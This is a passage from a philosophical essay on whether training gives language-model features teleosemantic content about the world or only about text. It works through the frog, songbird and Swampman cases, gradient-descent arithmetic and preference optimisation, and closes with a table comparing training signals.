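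John Haugeland did try to say what is missing. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A quirk of their eyes makes them also avoid harmless butterflies with red and green stripes. According to Haugeland, we can't say that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because the only biological standard is how a normal bird responds, and normal birds avoid the striped butterflies too. He thinks real representation requires a commitment to how objects must behave, which shows in a willingness to check one test against another. Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might depend on functions that learning or culture produced.

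Millikan's theory answers Haugeland's example more directly. Avoiding butterflies helped these birds when the butterflies were poisonous, so the state that makes the birds turn away should be about poison, not colour. Every bird that avoids a harmless striped butterfly is then in error, even though all its relatives do the same. The example is a problem only for a theory that identifies a state's content with whatever normally triggers it.

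Teleosemanticists agree with Hutto and Myin about the frog's eye, its tongue, its history and the correspondences that explain its success. They disagree about whether to call those correspondences truth conditions. Mann and Pain worry that this dispute may be merely verbal, and think Hutto and Myin avoid this only by requiring content to be intensional.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

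Selection can distinguish between descriptions better than Fodor's remark suggests. Suppose a sieve lets small beads through, and all the small beads are green. Every bead that gets through is green, but it gets through because it is small. The philosopher Elliott Sober used a case like this to distinguish the things a process selects from the property it selects them for. Similarly, flies helped frogs survive because they were nutritious. Catching equally small, dark and lively flies with no food value would not have helped.

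This doesn't identify a single property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes antelopes in which a change in haemoglobin increased the uptake of oxygen. This let them reach richer pasture on higher ground, which improved their health. Each of these effects helped the change to spread, so each has some claim to be its function. Similarly, the frog's mechanism spread because it detected small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them and feed itself. Millikan and Neander have different rules for choosing which effect is the function.

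Hutto and Myin need a rule as well. If the frog's target is small dark moving things, then snapping at the pellet is a success. To count it as a failure, they have to say the target is food, or flies, and on their theory only the history of selection can make that so. But if selection can single out food as the target, then it does distinguish food from small dark moving things.

Hutto and Myin could reply that a target needs no description, because the frog targets whatever is of the kind that fed its ancestors, however anyone describes it. But a truth condition needs no description either. A fly meets the condition that something of that kind is present, and a pellet doesn't, whichever words we use. So the argument from descriptions shows at most that the signal doesn't present its object in a particular way, not that it lacks a truth condition.

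Mann and Pain deny that content has to distinguish between ways of presenting the same thing. They describe a man, Fred, who reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a neighbour he is fond of, has died, and Fred is upset. The usual explanation is that his two beliefs present the same man in different ways. Millikan instead explains Fred's different reactions by the vehicles of his beliefs. Fred has two mental items that stand for one man, each linked to a different name. The beliefs that use them have the same truth condition but lead to different behaviour.

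If this explanation works, even human beliefs don't need intensional content. Even if it fails, a frog might still have content that is less fine-grained than a sentence's. According to Mann and Pain, Hutto and Myin find that idea workable in principle. This considerably weakens the argument from descriptions, so Hutto and Myin must rely mainly on the distinction between failing and being false.

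A more important problem is that defenders of teleosemantics disagree about the truth condition itself. Paul Pietroski illustrates this with an invented species, the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so escape predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. Only the escape helps them reproduce. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf that way, even though a kimu that has never met a snorf would run happily towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

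Millikan accepts the result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Neander and Schulte reply that content should serve the sciences of perception, according to which vision represents the surface features of objects before it represents what they are good for. Each side chooses the content that best suits a kind of explanation. If that choice is up to the theorist, then the content is a gloss in Egan's sense, and the history of the species doesn't settle whether the kimu is wrong about the flag.

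Karl Bergman thinks that some of this indeterminacy is harmless because it resembles vagueness. That seems right for extreme cases. When a brain-damaged frog snaps at its own leg, its signal is false whether the content is flies, food or small dark things. But when a frog snaps at a pellet, its signal is false on some of these candidate contents and not on others.

### Would content explain anything more?

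In an exchange below Hutto and Myin's summary of their book, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson offers a richer example than the frog. A young songbird listens to an adult and may then go months without singing. It sings poorly at first but slowly comes to match the adult's song. A deafened bird never learns the song, and some neurons respond to the adult's song before the young bird can sing. Thomson concludes that the bird's brain stores a representation of the song and uses the difference between the stored song and the bird's own singing to improve.

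Myin replies that listening changes the bird's brain in a way that affects what the bird learns later. He borrows the phrase "specificity without specification" to say that the change is specific to one song but doesn't describe it. Thomson answers that he means nothing more by "representation" than an inner state that systematically matches something and has the function of guiding behaviour by it.

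Unlike the frog's snap, the bird's learning involves a comparison, but the comparison corrects only the singing, not the stored pattern. A bird that had stored a distorted version of the song would learn to sing that version without detecting any error. If the stored pattern counts as inaccurate, it does so because the mechanism has the function of copying the adult's song. So the example relies on teleosemantics and can't provide independent support for it.

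In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) proposes a theory in which animals correct their own representations. He claims it meets six common demands on content. It explains how content arises without an interpreter, why the brain processes a state in ways that suit its content, and how content can affect behaviour. It also makes content determinate enough for the animal's purposes, ensures that content is about distant objects rather than the light reaching the eye, and allows content to be wrong.

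On Piccinini's theory, a nervous system builds a simulation of the animal's body and surroundings, uses it to guide behaviour and updates it based on the results. He calls such representations situated because they depend on constant interaction between the nervous system, the body and the environment. He defines a function as a stable contribution to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to its helping others, and he doesn't tie functions to past selection. The resulting contents can be more or less accurate, but they don't have full truth conditions, which he reserves for language.

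Suppose an animal sees a horse on a dark night and activates the state it has learned to use for cows. This state leads the animal to expect certain sights if it moves closer, and a moo if the creature makes a sound. When the creature neighs, a working system switches to its horse state. Piccinini says a state misrepresents when it predicts such evidence less well than another state available to the same animal.

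This improves on the frog example, because the animal's own activity reveals the failure. But a prediction can itself be false, so appealing to one assumes content. To avoid this, Piccinini would have to say only that the cow state prepares the animal for certain inputs, and that other inputs cause a different state to replace it. An enactivist can accept all of that. The definition also has the odd consequence that an animal with no horse state doesn't misrepresent a horse when it takes it for a cow, because it has no better state available.

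Piccinini says it doesn't matter whether the frog's signal is about flies, food or small dark things, as long as those labels apply to the same things in the frog's habitat. He notes, though, that frogs eat much more than flies. His view is reasonable for describing how a frog lives, but it doesn't settle whether the signal is accurate when only some of the labels apply, as with the pellet.

### From a function to a truth condition

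To get a truth condition from a function, a defender of teleosemantics has to identify what must be the case for the state to be true, without relying on an observer's interests. Some vagueness is acceptable, but the clear cases of error must not depend on which science is studying the state. The condition also has to belong to the state and not just to the behaviour, so that the state can be true when the behaviour fails and false when it succeeds. Millikan's theory meets this second requirement, but it meets the first only if there is a good reason, apart from a preference for one kind of explanation, to base the condition on the user's needs rather than on what the senses can detect.

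A defender of teleosemantics must also explain why a signal that fails its condition is false, when insulin released at the wrong time is only harmful. One way would be to find animal behaviour that depends on whether the animal's states are true or false, and that functions and correspondences don't explain. Neither the songbird nor the horse at night is clearly such a case. The other way is to argue that truth, at this level, is only the correspondence that a signal's function requires. If so, Hutto and Myin have described content but refused to call it that. To resist this argument, they must say what a human claim has, besides a function and a correspondence, that makes it true or false when the frog's signal is neither.

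## Does training select features for the information they carry?

On a teleosemantic theory, a state has a function only if its past effects help to explain why it is still there. Natural selection provides that explanation for the frog's signal. The rain direction has no ancestors, and exists because an algorithm adjusted a network's weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories usually trace functions to natural selection or to "some other similar process", so whether the rain direction has a function depends largely on how similar training is to natural selection.

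### One update

Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In pre-training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

Suppose a very simple model only has to predict whether the next token is "umbrella". It multiplies the rain score *s* by a weight *a* and turns the result into a probability:

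*p* = σ(*as*) = 1/(1 + e^−*as*)

On one passage the score is 2 and the weight is 1, so the model gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.88. The next token is indeed "umbrella". The loss is −log σ(*as*), and its gradient, the rate at which it changes as *a* increases, is:

−(1 − σ(*as*)) × *s* = −(1 − 0.88) × 2 ≈ −0.24

The gradient is negative, so a larger *a* would have given a smaller loss. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm raises *a* from 1 to about 1.02. On the same passage, the model would now give "umbrella" a probability of 0.886 instead of 0.881.

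If any other token had come next, the gradient would have been 0.88 × 2, or about 1.76, and *a* would have fallen to about 0.82. So one wrong prediction lowers the weight about as much as seven right ones raise it. At this score, *a* tends to rise only if "umbrella" comes next more than 88% of the time.

The terms in these formulas are a score, a weight and whether a certain token came next. None of them refers to rain, but training could still select for something to do with rain. Similarly, the chemistry of a frog's digestion can be described without mentioning flies, because enzymes break down protein whatever animal it came from. But to explain why frogs still snap at small dark things, a biologist has to look beyond one meal and say what usually supplied the protein.

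Similarly, the formula fully explains why *a* rose to 1.02 on this passage, but not why updates on thousands of passages by different writers kept raising it. This may be because the score was high on descriptions of rain, and people who describe rain often go on to mention umbrellas. Whether this explanation needs the rain itself or only the descriptions is a separate question. A more serious objection is that gradient descent isn't selection at all.

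### No population of rivals

In *Learning and Selection* (2008), Kingsbury asks whether learning can give a mental state a function the way natural selection gives one to a heart. The paper adapts David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn's definition of selection, which requires "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction" that cause some variants to replicate more than others. Kingsbury argues that without replication there is only sorting. For example, waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but surviving the waves isn't the function of a rock's hardness.

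In ordinary training there is one network, and nothing in it reproduces. You could treat each weight as the parent of its next value. That value arguably meets the conditions Kingsbury suggests for a copy, which must at least share some properties with the original, owe its existence to the original, and have some of those properties because the original did. But every weight would then have exactly one descendant, so none could out-reproduce a rival.

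Kingsbury allows that some learning may be selection. A pigeon in a box scratches around until it happens to peck a button that releases food, and then it pecks the button more often. Somebody who reads that Paris is the capital of France, by contrast, can learn this without trying out rival beliefs. Pre-training looks more like reading, because the text supplies the right token and the gradient gives the direction in which to move each weight. Post-training with rewards looks more like the pigeon's case, because the model produces various answers and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more probable.

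The philosopher Justin Garson thinks it is arbitrary to require that an item be copied to have a function. On his theory, an item can also get a function because it outlasts others. Neurons don't reproduce, but some persist longer than their neighbours because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one, and Garson thinks this is enough to give the piercing cry a function.

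Garson at first replied that the rocks on a beach don't form a population, since one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Critics pointed out that rocks do affect each other when they collide rolling down a mountain or grind together in a rock tumbler. Garson now says that the members of a population must affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource, as animals around a pool do. Colliding rocks don't meet this condition, because a hard rock that grinds down a soft one uses up nothing that the soft one needed.

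Features in a network can meet this condition. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can arrange the numbers in many different circles, each with different numbers next to each other. The random starting values contain traces of all the circles, but only three to five survive training. More survive when the network has more dimensions to hold them, so room in the activation space seems to be a shared resource. The network also needs several circles working together. When the researchers removed all but one, it could not do the sums, but with three its loss was close to zero.

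This is good evidence that circles compete inside a single network, though only in a toy task. It is weaker evidence that particular circles survived because of the information they carried. Every possible circle gives each number its own position, so the circles that disappeared could have carried the same information about the numbers. A circle's initial strength mattered more, since it had a 0.85 correlation with survival rate. Information is more relevant to why any circle survived at all, because training also shrank all the weights slightly at each step, and a circle that did nothing to lower the loss would presumably have faded away.

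### Changes in the right direction

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is its role in lowering the loss. They say the "crucial disanalogy" with evolution is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this difference matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

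That reason isn't strong enough. Water running downhill also follows a direction of descent, and nobody thinks a bend in a stream has a function. The difference also matters more than they suggest. A selected-effects function is a *past* effect that explains why something persists. But the weight in the example moved to 1.02 before the network had made any prediction with that value. The algorithm changed it because of what a slightly larger weight would have done.

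This is a problem for describing a single update as selection, but less of a problem for describing training as a whole that way, because updates on later passages can reverse earlier changes. If high rain scores had usually come before other tokens, later updates would have lowered *a* again. A weight that is still large after a million passages is large partly because of what the score contributed on those passages, and a selected-effects function requires that kind of history.

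### Weights and features

Training changes weights, but Goldstein and Levinstein hold that activations are the representations. A rain score lasts only while the model processes a passage. But the frog's signal is just as brief, and selection preserved the mechanism that produces it rather than the signal itself. On Millikan's theory, a mechanism's products can derive their functions from the mechanism's own function.

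It is harder to show that the direction is the right unit to assign a function to. Kingsbury imagines parts from other devices accidentally combining into something that opens cans. The handle, the cog and the blade each have a function, but the whole has no function. So even if every weight in a network has the function of lowering the loss, a direction that depends on thousands of them might not have a function.

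The arithmetic of training suggests an answer. In the simple model, an earlier weight *w* affects the prediction only through the score, so its gradient is a product:

(change in loss per unit of *s*) × (change in *s* per unit of *w*)

The first factor is −(1 − 0.88) × 1, or about −0.12, and it is the same for every earlier weight. The algorithm therefore adjusts all these weights according to how the score affected the prediction, so they don't come together by accident as the parts of the can-opener did. If *a* were 0, the first factor would be 0, so a direction that no later layer reads can't acquire a function this way, even if a probe can read it easily. In a real network the same weights affect many other directions, and each update sums all these effects, so any one direction may account for only a small part of it.

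### Learning from feedback

Shea's version of teleosemantics avoids much of the argument about what counts as selection because it accepts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. For example, a child may clap, see a parent smile, and learn when clapping has this effect. The clapping then has the function of making the parent smile, regardless of the species' evolutionary history.

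*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains this view with the case of Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a person, formed by chance in a swamp. On traditional teleosemantic theories, Swampman's states have no content because they have no history of selection. On Shea's theory, they can acquire content once Swampman acts, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

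Shea requires some history because he thinks nothing else separates success from failure. He imagines two monkeys that have just formed by chance. One reaches toward grapes and gets them, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first neither is making a mistake, because neither reach is *for* anything. Once getting grapes has reinforced the first monkey's way of reaching, it counts as a failure if that monkey misses.

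Gradient descent seems to fit this account well. It changes the network by comparing each prediction with what came next, and those comparisons explain why the network now predicts as it does. But people choose the loss, the training text and the rewards, so a critic could say that a feature's function derives from people, as the plaque's meaning does. Shea himself sets deliberate design aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

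Garson replies that in sexual selection, one animal's preferences shape another's bodily traits, but what a trait was selected for is still a fact about its history, not about anyone's present state of mind. The same seems true of the rain direction, since engineers wanted a model that predicted text and most of them never thought about rain.

### Selection of a feature and selection for a property

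If training counts as selection, it selected the rain direction along with the weights that produce it. That doesn't mean it selected the direction *for* carrying information about rain. In Sober's example, a sieve lets green beads through only because they are small.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 passages in a training set describe rain and contain a rain word, and the other 500 do neither. A feature that responded to descriptions of rain would give each passage the same score as a feature that responded to rain words. If the rest of the network were also the same, the predictions, losses and updates to *a* would be the same too. A complete record of these numbers wouldn't show which property the feature was for. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports that Fodor made a similar complaint about biological functions, using the example of flies and small, dark, flying things.

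The sieve example suggests asking which property made the difference, but the rain direction has two differences to explain: why the score was high, and why a high score led to a good prediction. The score may have been high because the passage contained "drizzle". The high score may have led to a good prediction because the writer was describing rain; a list of words containing "drizzle" might have continued quite differently. Neander's theory emphasizes the first explanation and Millikan's the second, so their disagreement about the frog also arises for gradient descent.

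Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the related problem that a network's structural match with one thing may be a by-product of its match with another, which explains the network's behaviour more directly. Comparing what the two things explain is a sensible test when one clearly explains more. It is less helpful here, because the words explain the score and the description explains the benefit.

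Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That is reasonable if two candidate contents explain the same things equally well. But different scores count as errors under the two candidates here, and a state's content was supposed to determine which scores are errors.

Real training sets are less tidy than the example. Their billions of passages will include some stock lists and some wordless downpours, and a single bad prediction can outweigh several good ones. Two properties leave a feature's function undetermined in this way only if they occurred together in all, or nearly all, of the passages that affected the feature.

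### Tests on altered data

A researcher can write passages that have one property without the other. Suppose 100 new passages describe rain without any rain word, and another 100 are stock lists that contain rain words but don't describe rain. If the score is high on 15 of the descriptions and 90 of the lists, the feature now responds mainly to words.

The scores don't show that the feature is *for* detecting words. If it is, there are 25 errors, made up of 15 high scores on descriptions and 10 low scores on lists. If it is for detecting descriptions of rain, there are 175 errors, made up of 85 low scores on descriptions and 90 high scores on lists. A high failure rate doesn't rule out the second view, because an item can have a function it rarely performs, and Kingsbury points out that most sperm never fertilise an egg.

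The researcher can also check which inputs made high scores useful. If "umbrella" often follows descriptions of rain that contain no rain word, but rarely follows stock lists, it was probably the descriptions. Another test is to train a second network on text in which the properties do not occur together, and see which features develop. This is like dropping small red beads through the sieve. It can show which property makes a difference to training, but the second network has its own training history, and the test does not change the history of the first.

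When all these tests favour the same property, there is a good case that training selected the feature for tracking it. More data won't settle the question if the feature responds to words but was useful in training because of descriptions, since the remaining disagreement is about which of those facts determines its function.

Some properties can't occur without each other in normal data. The moves in a legal game of Othello completely determine the board, so no legal game could show whether a feature tracks who holds a tile or the corresponding fact about the list of moves.

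### Two networks with the same weights

If content depends on history, two identical networks could differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and describe a case they call "Swamp LLM". One language model goes through pre-training and post-training in the usual way. Another gets random starting weights that, by coincidence, exactly match the trained model's. The two models respond identically to every prompt, but Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only the trained model's states have intrinsic meaning.

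Their first reason is that the accidental model has no causal history connecting its states to the world. This doesn't show that it lacks information in Hutto and Myin's sense, because its rain score would covary with descriptions of rain exactly as well as the trained model's does, and a probe for one would work on the other. Their second reason is stronger, and is the one Shea gives for the monkeys. Nothing selected the accidental model's states, so nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures.

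A downloaded copy of the trained model, by contrast, has its weights because the original had them. It therefore meets Kingsbury's conditions for being a copy and could inherit the original's functions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would begin to give the accidental model functions. The model already fits the training data as well as its twin does, so more of the same training might hardly change it, yet its states would gain content. Without further training, they might never gain any. Swampman would start learning at once, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so the accidental model could answer questions for years without any of its states being true or false.

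Cao notes that accounts of this kind are hard to reconcile with many people's intuitions about Swampman, and with sciences such as psychology and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. They are also hard to reconcile with research on neural networks. Probes and interventions would give the same results on both models, so a researcher with only the weights could never find out whether a high rain score was false.

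A defender can reply that many ordinary properties are historical, such as Garson's examples of being a sibling and being an igneous rock. Two people could be exactly alike although only one of them is your sister. But being your sister doesn't affect how someone's muscles work, and by the same reasoning a state's content doesn't affect how a network produces its output. Hutto and Myin made the same point about the frog's tongue. The present weights and activations are enough to explain what the network's rain direction does, though history may explain why the network has it.

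In the other case, "Lucky Pre-Training", both models are trained. One goes through pre-training and post-training, while the other goes through only pre-training and happens to end up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second model has only the content that pre-training can provide, so any state that got its content from post-training in the first model has no content in the second.

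Suppose two models both say that it rained in Cairo when it didn't, and the same internal state is responsible in each. The first model's training included a stage that rewarded factual accuracy, while the second was trained only to predict text. If the state got its function from that extra stage, it could be false in the first model and neither true nor false in the second. Whether the second model's state is also false depends on whether training to predict text can give a state a function that concerns the weather.

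## Are the functions that training gives a feature about the world or only about text?

A language model has no direct contact with rain, and its pre-training loss depends only on which token comes next. So even if training gives the rain direction a function, that function may concern only what people write about rain. In that case, the direction would be performing its function correctly when it scores high on the false report from Cairo.

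Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) give the most developed argument that some of these functions concern the world itself. On their view, a state represents something outside language if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

### Information at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human text bears an imprint of the world because people who write about something, such as rain, have usually experienced it. They argue that this imprint goes beyond vocabulary. Storytellers tend to put events in the order in which they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and writers tend to put words for closely related things near one another.

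*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) counters that a model learns only patterns in the way people talk about the world, such as that "Paris" appears near "France" and "capital". This fairly describes the model's input, but patterns in language can carry information about patterns in the world. For example, someone who read ten years of a town's carefully reported newspaper could work out which months are wettest there without visiting.

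The information weakens as it passes from the weather through the text to the rain score. Suppose the score matches what a passage describes 95% of the time, and passages match the actual weather 90% of the time. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the score matches the weather in 86% of cases (both match in 85.5%, and two mismatches cancel out in 0.5%). This covariation is still reliable, which is all that Hutto and Myin require for carrying information.

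A defender can also point out that people learn a great deal from others, including ideas such as democracy. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because our ideas of it came, through other people, from those who had handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain of testimony. If they are right, the model's dependence on human writers explains how its states came to have meaning, and doesn't imply that they have meaning only for an interpreter.

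Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the chain leaves something out. When a writer who has been close to a fire describes it, the sentences preserve only what people can share in language. Human readers can use their own experience to fill in much of what is missing. Someone who has never seen uranium, for example, has handled metal and been ill. On Cojocariu's account, a child first gets to know cats by meeting them, then attaches the word "cat" to a connection that already exists. A model starts with the words and never has that direct contact. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with things is "a substantial difference from the biological case".

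The comparison with testimony shows that someone can think about a thing without having been near it, but not that every link in a chain of testimony has content. A photocopier that duplicates an article about uranium is also a link, and nobody thinks its drum is about uranium. One proposal is that speakers differ from photocopiers because they have intentions, such as the intention to use a word as other people use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that language models lack them, and that deference to human usage can't replace them. Their conclusion concerns what a model writes. It doesn't directly rule out content in a model's internal states, since on Millikan's theory a frog's signal has content even though the frog presumably intends nothing by it. For Coelho Mollo and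 Millière, the model differs from the photocopier because it meets the second condition, having a function.

### Preferring the accurate answer

They distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and the model succeeds if it gets the token right. Ultimate functions are whatever the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real event accurately or solving a practical problem. Similarly, a frog's tongue has the proximate function of shooting out and the ultimate function of catching food by doing so.

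Post-training is their main source of ultimate functions. In their example, developers take a model that can already follow instructions and ask human judges to compare pairs of answers. The judges choose whichever answer contains more truth and less falsehood, and ignore everything else. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. If *g* is the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since the process began, and *r* is the same factor for the rejected answer, the loss on one pair is:

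−log σ(*β*(log *g* − log *r*))

The constant *β* sets how strongly the method discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. At the start, *g* and *r* are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of "It stayed dry in Cairo" and halves that of "It rained in Cairo", the loss on this pair falls to 0.22.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this process selects internal states because they carry information that makes answers true, so whether such a state succeeds depends on the world outside the text. The model need not be very accurate and may still sometimes invent facts. They limit the claim to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy. They think helpfulness and harmlessness arguably involve the world too, because an answer helps only if its advice works.

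Grindrod (*Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, 2024) finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's states have meaning, when pre-training accounts for most of what the model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since simple animals have meaningful states and a complicated system might produce impressive results without any.

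That answers Grindrod's version of the objection, but a related problem remains. The rain direction existed before the judges began work, and the method discourages large changes, so the direction might have survived post-training only because there was little pressure to change it. A useless direction could survive for the same reason. To show that the judges' choices gave the rain direction a function, researchers would need evidence that those choices affected it, for example by making later layers rely on it more when the model answers factual questions.

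### Compression and hidden causes

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes produce functions that concern the world. They start from a result by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues showing that predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task. A program can use a model's predictions to store text, and a token to which the model gave probability *p* takes up −log₂ *p* bits. The token "umbrella" takes up 0.18 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.88, and 6.6 bits if the probability was 0.01. The total number of bits for all the tokens is both the size of the file and the model's total loss, so lowering the loss shortens the file.

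A model can compress text by tracking latent variables, which help to explain the data without appearing in them directly. Suppose there are 10 kinds of weather, 1,000 ways of describing each, and 50 things that a writer might mention next, such as umbrellas or wet streets. A model that memorised the probability of each continuation after each description would need 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 entries. A model that first sorted the descriptions by kind of weather, the latent variable here, would need 10,000 entries for the sorting and 10 × 50 = 500 for the predictions. Since there are far more descriptions than situations, training should favour internal states that track latent variables.

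Coelho Mollo and Millière think training gives features functions about the world only in limited areas, where the text has the right sort of structure. Their best example is Othello-GPT. They also suggest that a prompt can set up a temporary function. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, a model saw a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes and had to supply the code for another colour, such as cyan. Whether it succeeded depended on what that colour looks like, though the model's weights stayed the same and any function would last only as long as the prompt.

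### Statistics and beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rejects both conclusions on teleosemantic grounds. It argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their labels for a model's answers. It adds that a system can understand things without being directed at the world.

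The compression argument seems too weak to show that a feature is about the world rather than only about text. In the weather example, the model saves just as many entries if its latent variable is the weather *as described*. A novel in which it rains goes on to mention umbrellas, and so does a false report of rain. The Othello example can't separate the two possibilities, because the moves determine the board. But descriptions of the weather sometimes differ from the actual weather, and when they do, the next token usually fits the description.

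A defender of the view that these functions are about the world could point to agreement between texts, but training on text favours the truth only to the extent that writers agree because what they say is true. If twenty newspapers report the same storm because it happened, one internal variable for the storm would help a model predict all twenty reports. If all twenty copied a mistaken story from one news agency, a variable for the agency's story would predict the reports better than a variable for the weather.

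"Co-occurrence statistics" goes too far the other way, because these statistics describe a whole body of text, whereas the rain score rises and falls from one passage to the next. If a high score is accurate or inaccurate about anything textual, it is more likely to be about the current passage, for instance that the passage describes rain. Ruyant takes a similar view of whole models in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have put together, and that people mostly use them to generate fictitious examples of it.

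The paper's claim about fine-tuning is harder to answer. The loss for a pair of answers contains no term for truth, so the facts affect it only through the judges' choices. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers about whether it rained somewhere, and choose the true answer 950 times. A state that tracked the weather perfectly would favour the judges' preferred answer in 950 cases, while one that tracked the judges' beliefs perfectly would favour it in all 1,000. In the 50 cases where the judges were wrong, training makes the true answer less probable.

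Training differs from the frog's case because a false answer earns the full reward if the judges believe it, whereas a pellet doesn't feed a frog, whatever anyone takes it for. Millikan's theory looks at the conditions under which using a signal has helped, and here the condition seems to be that the judges would agree. The defender can reply that the judges mostly agreed with answers because the answers were true. Information about the weather led to true answers, which led to approval, which shaped the weights. Each step helps to explain the result, as oxygen, pasture and health each helped to explain the spread of the antelopes' haemoglobin. So there is some reason to think that the function concerns the weather, but it is weaker than the reason to think that the frog's concerns food, because approval shaped the weights even when the answers were false.

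*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more broadly that nothing guarantees that a model stays in any representational relation to the world, because people can alter the training text, the ratings and the prompts as they like. But on a historical theory, a feature's function depends on what the judges actually rewarded, even if they could have rewarded falsehoods. Similarly, an experimenter who surrounds a frog with pellets doesn't change the function that evolution gave its prey detector.

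Training could give a feature a function that matches no ordinary concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the idea that a model's contents are partly "alien", because prediction and reward may pick out properties that people have no word for. A feature shaped by a trillion tokens of text and then by a few thousand judgments might be about something between rain, writing about rain and what a judge would accept about rain.

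### A model on Mars

Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection and asks what it selects against. A frog's signal helps the frog eat, and the same frog goes hungry when the signal fails. In preference training, one party carries the signal and another faces the consequences when it fails. The judges live in the world and check answers against their beliefs about it, while the model receives only an adjustment that makes similar answers more or less probable. Cojocariu concludes that the model gets its connection to the world from its judges.

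Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth, so "heavy" and "light" slowly change meaning in practice. "Outside" now means a deadly near-vacuum, and a storm brings dust. Living there changes the settlers' language, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air, and this will continue until a later model is trained on the settlers' own writing. Cojocariu says the model's states follow text about a world, which becomes apparent when the world changes before the text does.

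Although the advice would be bad, the model's states could still have been about the world. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets also keeps snapping at them, and on Millikan's theory its signal is then false. If the model's states had acquired functions that concern breathable air, its advice on Mars would be the same kind of error. A settler who had just woken up might make the same mistake.

Unlike the settler, the model has no way to find out. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) treats this as a separate matter from content. Reynolds calls an output answerable to something if a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model trained on text can inherit the effects of corrections that people made long ago, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires a current route by which a new mismatch can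 affect the output. In Reynolds's example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that has learned what such reports sound like, but only the instrument's version is exposed to checks that would reveal an error. The Mars case shows that the model lacks live answerability. Giving it a pressure gauge to read would supply some, without changing how its features got their functions.

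Cojocariu has a second argument that doesn't depend on Mars. The cell in the frog's eye stops firing if you take away the fly, but the rain score stays the same if you take away the rain and leave the report. He calls the first relation coupling and the second mere ancestry. Frogs and language models do differ in this way, but most human beliefs about distant things are like the rain score. If a museum in another country burned down tonight, you would go on believing it was standing until somebody told you, and your belief would be false in the meantime.

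### Rewards that don't depend on a judge

Developers increasingly use rewards that don't depend on human opinion. The machine learning conference ICML (2026) listed a workshop on "RL from World Feedback" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). In the simplest version, a model writes a program to sort lists, a computer runs it on twenty lists, and the model earns 1 point if every list is sorted correctly and 0 otherwise. If every programmer wrongly believed that a certain command sorted lists, a program that relied on it would still score 0.

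| Training signal | What success depends on | Can a falsehood that everyone believes succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | What the writer wrote | Yes |
| Preference for accuracy | Which answer the judge thinks is true | Yes |
| Tests of code | What the program does when it runs | Only if the tests contain the same mistake |
| Proof checker | Whether each step follows by formal rules | No, but the formal statement may differ from the intended one |
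| Robot's attempt at a task | Whether a sensor registers the right outcome | Only if something fools the sensor |

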